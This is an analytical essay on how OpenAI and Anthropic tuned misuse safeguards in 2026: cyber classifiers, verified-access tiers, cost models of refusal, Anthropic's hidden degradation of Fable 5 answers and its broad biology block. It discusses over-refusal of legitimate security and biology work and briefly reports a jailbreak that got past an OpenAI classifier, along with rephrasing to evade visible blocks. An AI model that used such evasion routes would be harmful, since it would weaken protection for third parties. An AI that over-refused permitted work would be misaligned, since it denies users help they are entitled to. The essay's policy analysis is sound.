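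Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, found that 6.1% of its customers that pay for AI were paying for platforms that offer open and Chinese models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Fortune attributes the appeal of open models to lower prices, easier customisation and more control over data. Safeguards may have contributed to the rise, but these figures can't show by how much.

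When a safeguard drives users to another model, the harm to third parties depends on which users switch. If an attacker gets the same help from the other model, the developer should count this as lower protection, not as a separate harm. But the developer also loses the chance to catch the attacker. CBS News points out that Anthropic could detect and ban accounts whose use of Claude might have supported biological weapons development partly because it runs the model itself. It could not have seen the same conversations if the users had been running a downloaded model.

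When a model refuses to help an engineer fix a flaw and she switches to another model, outsiders may be better off than if she had given up, because she can still fix it. Lawfare argued after the attack that Chinese open models were filling a gap that America's leading developers had left. As open models improve, that gap matters less, but refusals also provide less protection.

### Rerouting and verification in February 2026

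OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards show how a developer can try to reduce these harms. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own risk framework. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached that level and applied the classification as a precaution.

OpenAI trained the model to answer low-risk dual-use requests in full and to refuse harmful ones, such as requests for working malware. It trained the model to help with high-risk dual-use requests as much as it could while leaving out the dangerous part.

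Two classifiers then checked the conversation. A fast one picked out anything about cybersecurity, and a slower one that uses reasoning classified how risky the material was. OpenAI tested the slower classifier on deliberately difficult examples. It caught 77.8% of the harmful or high-risk user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were actually harmful or high-risk. For the model's answers, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%, so about three in four flagged answers were less risky than their classification. That proportion could be quite different in ordinary traffic.

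At first, OpenAI could reroute a user's whole account to GPT-5.2 after detecting high-risk traffic, and the user could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying her identity. OpenAI said it planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases. That would be an improvement for a programmer whose one question about passwords had triggered the classifier, because her other work would stay on the better model.

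Under the verification programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, anyone logged in could use the model's advanced abilities at first, and only people who often made high-risk requests had to verify. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justified the programme on the grounds that dual-use requests such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" are ambiguous.

### Expansion in April and May

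In April, OpenAI extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also added higher levels of access, which gave vetted security companies, organisations and researchers a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. This model refused fewer requests and could examine programs for malware without their source code. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that objective checks should determine access as far as possible. But OpenAI still makes much of that decision, because it sets the checks and approves the applicants.

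OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) described three levels of access. In one example, a user wanted a working demonstration of a published flaw, which can show whether a repair has succeeded. With ordinary GPT-5.5, the request either triggered a block or led to safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the model built the demonstration but declined to run it against a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI limited to defenders of critical infrastructure, would help with that.

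By August the programme was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of cybersecurity products, and had two levels. Daybreak Blue removed the separate classifiers from general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, while Daybreak Red gave access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed a set of advanced requests, such as getting around a login check:

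| Option | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the classifiers hardly helped because the model itself refused nearly all of these requests. Karne found the same overlap between monitors and refusals, and here it affects users. A developer that wants to help verified engineers may therefore have to change the model's training as well as remove the classifiers. The test does not measure Blue's value for everyday defence, because it consists of the kind of work that OpenAI reserves for Red.

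### Who gets looser safeguards on Astra?

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interfere with legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted. It opened advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers and said Daybreak Blue users would get access later.

On 21 November, OpenAI still gave Blue users Astra with the ordinary safeguards. By 30 November, it had made an exception for Blue users inside organisations that also had Red approval, according to OpenAI. The terms on that date were:

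| User | Safeguards on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Not approved for Daybreak | Ordinary |
| Individual with Daybreak Blue | Ordinary |
| Daybreak Blue user in an organisation approved for Red | Reduced refusals |
| Daybreak Red user | Reduced refusals |

Even approved users had to turn Daybreak on for a request. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, always required Red. Individuals could not apply for Red, although OpenAI said it might make a few exceptions. A self-employed security tester could therefore pass every check open to her and still get the same refusals from Astra as everyone else. She could get fewer refusals from other models, such as GPT-6 Sol.

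In February, OpenAI had given the advanced abilities to everyone who logged in, and had asked frequent users to verify. With Astra, it gave them only to organisations it had approved. This restriction is understandable for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own, but it undermines the argument against deciding centrally who may defend themselves. Some researchers say Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, 2026).

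### Why verification can beat a better classifier

Verification tells the developer something about the sender that a classifier can't learn from the text alone. Let $p$ be the chance that the sender is an attacker and $h$, as before, the harm of a misuse in lost harmless answers. Refusing is worthwhile if

$$p \times h > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+h}.$$

If $h$ is 1,000, the developer should refuse when $p$ is above about 0.1%. Suppose 1% of the unverified people who send the login-page question are attackers, but only 0.02% of the verified people who send it are. The developer should refuse the unverified senders and answer the verified ones, even though both groups ask the same question.

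Trusted access reduces false positives without reducing protection only if it lets no additional attackers through. In the earlier example with 1,000 engineers and 10 attackers, the programme approved 800 engineers and one attacker with a stolen account, so protection fell slightly. A developer could try to make up for this by tightening the safeguards on unverified users. This would affect fewer honest people than before, because only 200 of the engineers are still unverified.

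That solution disadvantages the 200 engineers left outside the programme. Attackers were about 1% of the original group but are 4.3% of the people left outside, so the developer has more reason to distrust anyone without verification. An honest engineer who isn't verified can end up worse off than if the programme had never existed.

### What trusted access costs

OpenAI's identity check requires a photograph of a government document, which an outside company, Persona, processes (Willison, 2026). By autumn, individual applicants also had to be adults with a paid plan and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Someone who loses both the key and the recovery codes may lose the account permanently. These requirements make a verified account harder to steal, but an engineer has to meet them before she knows whether OpenAI will approve her.

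Verification doesn't replace monitoring. In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might not be available with zero data retention, especially when customers reached them through another company's platform, where OpenAI could see less of what they were doing. In November, Daybreak approval still didn't include zero retention by default. Users can therefore get fewer refusals but less privacy, and when they examine a break-in, the people in the records lose some privacy too.

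The programme also excludes people who can't document their profession. Students, volunteers who maintain free software and testers between jobs may do useful security work without an employer to vouch for it. Excluding a volunteer whose code runs in thousands of products could harm far more third parties than excluding an employee who checks one company's website. OpenAI gives selected maintainers of important free software conditional access to its security tools, but this doesn't help maintainers it hasn't found.

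OpenAI acknowledges that a bad actor might pass its vetting, that its identity-checking company might make a mistake, and that banned users might return under new names. A security key protects against stolen passwords, but not against an approved employee who misuses the model or an attacker who has taken over an employee's computer.

A dishonest verified user adds more danger when the ordinary safeguards are harder to beat. The UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking GPT-5.3-Codex with its blocking classifier in place and developed a jailbreak that worked on 78% of the test requests within 200 tries at each. An attacker with that jailbreak had little need for a stolen account. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As the ordinary safeguards get stronger, a verified account becomes more valuable to a thief,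 and the developer has to check and monitor its trusted users more carefully.

### A ranking that reverses

The choice between a blanket block and trusted access can change once the developer counts the software that refused engineers leave unpatched. Suppose that each refused engineer loses \$50 of work, that applying takes \$10 of each engineer's time and that one successful attack costs outsiders \$100,000 (all the numbers are invented). The expected harm to outsiders from refusing one engineer is

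$$v = q \times (1-d) \times e \times L,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the answer would have led to a repair, $d$ is the chance that she gets equivalent help elsewhere, $e$ is the chance that an attacker exploits the flaw because she didn't repair it, and $L$ is the loss from an attack. If $q$ is 10%, $d$ is zero, $e$ is 1% and $L$ is \$100,000, then $v$ is \$100.

| | Blanket block | Trusted access |
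|---|---|---|
| Work lost by refused engineers | \$50,000 | \$10,000 |
| Time spent on applications | \$0 | \$10,000 |
| Attack through the stolen account | \$0 | \$100,000 |
| **User cost and misuse** | **\$50,000** | **\$120,000** |
| Attacks on software left unpatched | \$100,000 | \$20,000 |
| **Total** | **\$150,000** | **\$140,000** |

If we count only user cost and misuse, the block is better than trusted access by \$70,000. But the block refuses 800 more engineers, and the flaws they leave open cost outsiders an extra \$80,000, so trusted access is better by \$10,000 overall. Trusted access comes out ahead whenever $v$, the cost to outsiders per refused engineer, is above \$87.50.

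Other models affect both sides of this comparison. If half of the refused engineers could get the same help from an open model, $v$ would fall to \$50 and the block would again be better, with a total of \$100,000 against \$130,000 for trusted access. If attackers also had a one-in-two chance of succeeding without the stolen account, that account would add only \$50,000 of expected harm. The total for trusted access would then fall to \$80,000, making it the better choice. A developer can therefore get whichever ranking it prefers by assuming that only attackers, or only engineers, can turn to other models.

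The developer could estimate $q$ by asking verified users how often an answer led to a repair. These users are probably more skilled than the people the developer turned away, so the estimate would be too high for many refused engineers. Using it would still be better than leaving $v$ out of the calculation, which means assuming that refusing an engineer never harms anyone else.

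## How did Anthropic choose among safeguards for Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic had to choose safeguards against two risks when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It secretly weakened some of the model's answers to keep rival developers from using it to build powerful AI systems, but gave up the secrecy the next day. It also sent almost all biology questions to an older model to keep anyone from using Fable 5 to make biological weapons. This let Anthropic release Fable 5 without waiting for a more precise classifier. In August, it narrowed the range of biology questions it sent to the older model.

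### Weaker answers without a notice

Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard in the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety. The safeguard covers requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing the chips they run on. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, quotes the original passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

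The system openly switched users to Claude Opus 4.8 when they asked about hacking or biology. Fable 5 still answered questions about training a large model, but Anthropic deliberately made those answers worse without telling the user. The card lists three ways to weaken the answers: altering the prompt, steering the model's activations and adding a small set of retrained parameters. The last two resemble the refusal steering and the adapters that Lowet and Kurzeja tested, except that Anthropic used them to make the model less useful on one subject.

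Anthropic said it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. But such terms are least effective against customers who are most willing to break them, so Anthropic wanted a safeguard that didn't depend on their cooperation.

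Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the backlash, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target and produce "very few false positives". This argument has some merit, because an attacker can learn from each visible block which wording to avoid and rephrase until a request gets through. To stop him, the developer has to block similar requests too, including many from honest users. If the safeguard is hidden, an attacker who doesn't know that his answer is worse has no reason to rephrase.

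The argument is weaker for the rivals Anthropic had in mind. A company that trains large models measures how well its code runs and can compare several models' answers to the same question. Anthropic had also published examples of the topics that triggered the safeguard.

Anthropic estimated that about 0.03% of traffic would be affected, as Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports. That is 300 requests in a million. It includes the requests Anthropic meant to weaken, so there would be fewer false positives than that. But the burden was very uneven. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki that summarises the original card, the affected traffic was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all requests, as many as

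$$\frac{0.03\%}{0.1\%} = 30\%$$

of their requests would have got a weakened answer. If they were heavy users and sent 1% of all requests, the share would be at most 3%.

### The objections and the reversal

Researchers began to object within hours. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the model in his own field, and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier to switch these requests to a weaker model. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the policy strengthened the case that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected on behalf of people who develop AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research.

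Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI disputed the safety argument, saying that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. He proposed instead, as quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), that the company with the top model should stop using it for frontier work and everyone else should have access. Howard has a good point if the danger is the overall pace of AI development, because Anthropic, the company at the front, exempted itself from its restriction. But his proposal does not address Anthropic's other worry, that developers with weaker safeguards will catch up.

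On 10 June, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From that week, flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. The company warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. It told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such terms are standard in the industry and argued, on national security grounds, that foreign adversaries shouldn't be able to use Claude to get more out of their own chips. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Lambert said the change met one of his main concerns but didn't fully repair the broken trust.

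### Hidden or visible?

Neither version is better in every respect. The visible one leaves users better informed, but Anthropic expected it to produce more false positives. The hidden one may have protected better because it was harder to probe. Either could have given users better answers, since Anthropic hasn't said whether a weakened Fable 5 was better or worse than Opus 4.8.

One can still compare the two for honest users. If $n$ is the number of harmless requests a safeguard affects and $c$ is the average loss from each, the visible version burdens them less when

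$$\frac{n_{\text{visible}}}{n_{\text{hidden}}} < \frac{c_{\text{hidden}}}{c_{\text{visible}}}.$$

Suppose a researcher loses \$500 of work when she unknowingly relies on a weakened answer, but only \$10 when she sees a notice and looks elsewhere (the numbers are invented). The visible version is then better for users unless it affects more than 50 times as many harmless requests. A modest rise in false positives would be far smaller than that, so Anthropic was probably right to reverse its decision, at least for users.

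The least-restrictive-means test doesn't help much here because the two versions restrict people in different ways. Two related requirements are more useful. Childress and colleagues ask health officials for public justification, and the Oversight Board asks platforms for clear rules. Anthropic published its rule, but users couldn't tell when it had affected their requests, so they couldn't contest mistakes.

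The speed of the reversal also weakens Anthropic's defence that visible safeguards take time to get right. Anthropic announced one within a day and promised to deliver it within the week. Either a visible safeguard had been feasible at launch or the replacement was rough, which would fit the warning about false positives.

Both versions could harm third parties. Patients may suffer if a medical AI tool works less well because its builder trusted a weakened answer. Far more people may suffer if a careless developer builds a dangerous model with Claude's help. Nobody has estimated either harm, and Anthropic's uncertainty about the second makes it hard to justify deceiving users to prevent it.

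Anthropic's judgement is harder to trust here than in cybersecurity, where it loses customers if it blocks too much. A developer gains from blocking its competitors, so it may block too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presents the restriction as a response to the risks of faster AI development, but refers to the same measures as "competitive use safeguards" in the title of a later section.

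### Why Anthropic blocked almost all of biology

Anthropic already had a classifier that blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it kept that classifier on Fable 5. But Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was no longer certain this was enough, because models had become better at practical science and well-resourced groups might want help with dangerous research.

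Anthropic gave the example of a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, did better than specialised protein models without explicit training for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

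According to the system card, Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts and improve the team's chances of success. The trials behind these judgements were small. One compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet.

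In August, Anthropic explained that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It chose to launch with almost all biology blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In effect it had three options:

| Option in June | Users outside biology | Biology users | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | No risk from a public Fable 5 |
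| Release with almost all biology blocked | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Some risk |
| Release with only the older, narrow classifier | Fable 5 | Fable 5 for most questions | More risk |

Users had little reason to prefer the delay to the early release. A biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 got roughly what she would have got if Anthropic had released nothing, and everyone else got a better model sooner. Even the disease modeller who couldn't say "Hello" to Fable 5 lost only the time he spent trying.

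Releasing the model early was riskier for third parties than withholding it, because people can jailbreak a public model. The potential victims of an attack therefore had the strongest reason to object to an early release, but the complaints came from biologists. They were comparing the broad block with the narrow one, which was clearly better for them.

Choosing between the broad and narrow blocks requires balancing. If fallback costs an honest user a fifth of an answer's value and leaves an attacker with nothing useful, it is worthwhile when

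$$p \times h > 0.2 \times (1-p),$$

where $p$ is again the chance that the sender is an attacker and $h$ the harm of a misuse. Suppose that one useful answer adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe as bad as a billion lost answers (again, the numbers are invented). Then $h$ is 100,000, and fallback is worthwhile if more than about one sender in 500,000 is an attacker. With stakes like these, a developer can reasonably block a subject in which practically everyone is honest.

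This calculation doesn't justify blocking a question about cholesterol, however, because the answer wouldn't help an attacker and $h$ is close to zero. Anthropic blocked such questions because its classifier couldn't yet reliably tell them from dangerous ones, especially when a skilled attacker disguised what he wanted. Blocking requests that were probably innocent provided a safety margin to make up for that weakness. The margin should shrink as the classifier improves, and Anthropic said from the start that it intended to narrow the block.

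### The August revision

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution, which lists permitted and forbidden content, to describe harmless uses in detail. It also asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Anthropic then produced new training data from the revised text, retrained the classifier and checked that the classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research. By then, flagged questions went to a newer model, Opus 5.

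Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic defended this by citing cases in which beneficial and harmful research look the same. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure drop sharply.

Anthropic has made two different claims about its 85% improvement. In August it said that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the safeguards fired 85% less often for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks had come from elementary questions and 100 from professional research. An 85% drop in the first group alone would leave 135 + 100 = 235 fallbacks, a drop of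 76.5% overall. Both claims can be true only if nearly all of the earlier fallbacks came from elementary questions, or if the classifier also became more lenient towards research.

The word "generally" leaves open whether the new classifier catches every dangerous request that the old one caught. If it does, it protects people at least as well and is better for users, and about 85% of fallbacks before August had protected nobody. If it misses some, Anthropic gave up a little protection for a large gain to users, which might still be a good trade.

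Under the least-restrictive-means test, the June block was defensible if Anthropic had no milder classifier that protected as well. Keeping the broad block after building such a classifier would have failed the test. Anthropic began with a strict block while it was uncertain and loosened it about two months later, much as the German court expected legislators to do. It also chose fallback over refusal, at least in its own apps.

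The early release gave users less extra time with the model than Anthropic had planned. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the system card, Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June after a US export-control directive and later brought it back with the new cybersecurity classifier.

### Verified biologists

A better classifier couldn't help virologists much, because their ordinary work is what Anthropic wants to block. In June, Anthropic promised that some biomedical researchers would get access to the model's biology skills "in the coming weeks". At the start of September, it announced that it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Approved professionals get a version of the model whose biology safeguards allow research and development, while the other safeguards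 stay in place. Arab 48's *أنثروبيك" تنقل الذكاء الاصطناعي إلى "التجارب البيولوجيّة* (2026) lists the programme's scope as drug discovery, biological research, clinical development and manufacturing.

By mid-November, researchers could apply through the programme for the newest model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The programme spares those it accepts much of the burden that remained after the August revision. If the vetting works, this is better than loosening the classifier for everyone.

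It also leaves people out, as OpenAI's cybersecurity programme does. In September, only some US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit others in the US and abroad. A laboratory in Brazil studying dengue would have had to use an Opus model, however good its credentials. Any resulting delay would affect patients who had no part in the choice.

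Nobody knows how much patients lose because of the block. Anthropic reported at launch that its experts had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, which suggests that blocked researchers missed something valuable. But Arab 48 cites an August review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, which found that most projects at companies specialising in AI drug discovery had not yet reached clinical trials. A few months without Fable 5 have therefore probably not deprived any patient of a treatment so far, and a later loss would be very hard to trace to the block.

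Anthropic has also built its own laboratory for physical biology experiments near San Francisco, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026), although a spokesperson said the lab is not specifically for drug discovery. Howard's complaint about AI research could apply here too, since the company's scientists could use abilities that most outside biologists could not. This gives outsiders a reason to want evidence that the block was necessary. It doesn't prove a commercial motive, though, and the danger from biological weapons is much better established than the danger from competing AI developers.

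The protection that fallback provides also needs rechecking. The system card says blocked biology questions go to the latest Opus model, and Opus models keep improving. In Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without its safeguards, while Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users, scored 79.1%. This is one test, and the public version of Opus 5.5 has its own biology classifier. But if flagged questions now go to Opus 5.5, that classifier is the main barrier to attackers, and any lack of ability in the model is a much smaller one.

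### Numbers that Anthropic has not published

The most important missing number is how much misuse the broad biology classifier prevented beyond what refusal training and the older classifier for biological weapons would have stopped. Anthropic says its new measures "significantly reduce" the risk from new weapons compared with releasing the model without them, but gives no figure. It also concedes that a determined, well-funded state could have a significant chance of getting at the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights, which no classifier would prevent.

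To judge the August revision, outsiders would need to know what share of dangerous requests the classifier caught before and after the change. For the hidden safeguard and its replacement, they would need to know how many harmless requests each affected. The original card estimated 0.03% of traffic, but the revised card says only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. To judge the verification programme, they would need to know how many honest applicants it turns away and how long the others wait.

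Anthropic has a reason to withhold some of this information, since detailed catch rates could show attackers which attempts are least likely to be caught. It could still share those rates with independent evaluators, and it could publish the number of applicants it rejects without helping attackers. The American version of the least-restrictive-means test requires whoever imposes a restriction to show that milder options would protect less. Anthropic's public evidence would not meet that test for either safeguard.

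In September, Anthropic reported actual cases of possible misuse. Engadget's *Anthropic has set up a bio research lab for physical experiments* says that the company flagged and stopped several scientists who were using its models to create potential biological weapons. A Reuters report in The Korea Times is more cautious. It says that Anthropic found examples in which its systems could have been used towards such weapons, and that the claim met some scepticism. Neither report says whether the scientists used Fable 5 or which safeguard caught them. If monitoring caught them, the cases would be evidence for watching accounts and keeping records, but little evidence either way on whether Anthropic needed to block almost all of biology.
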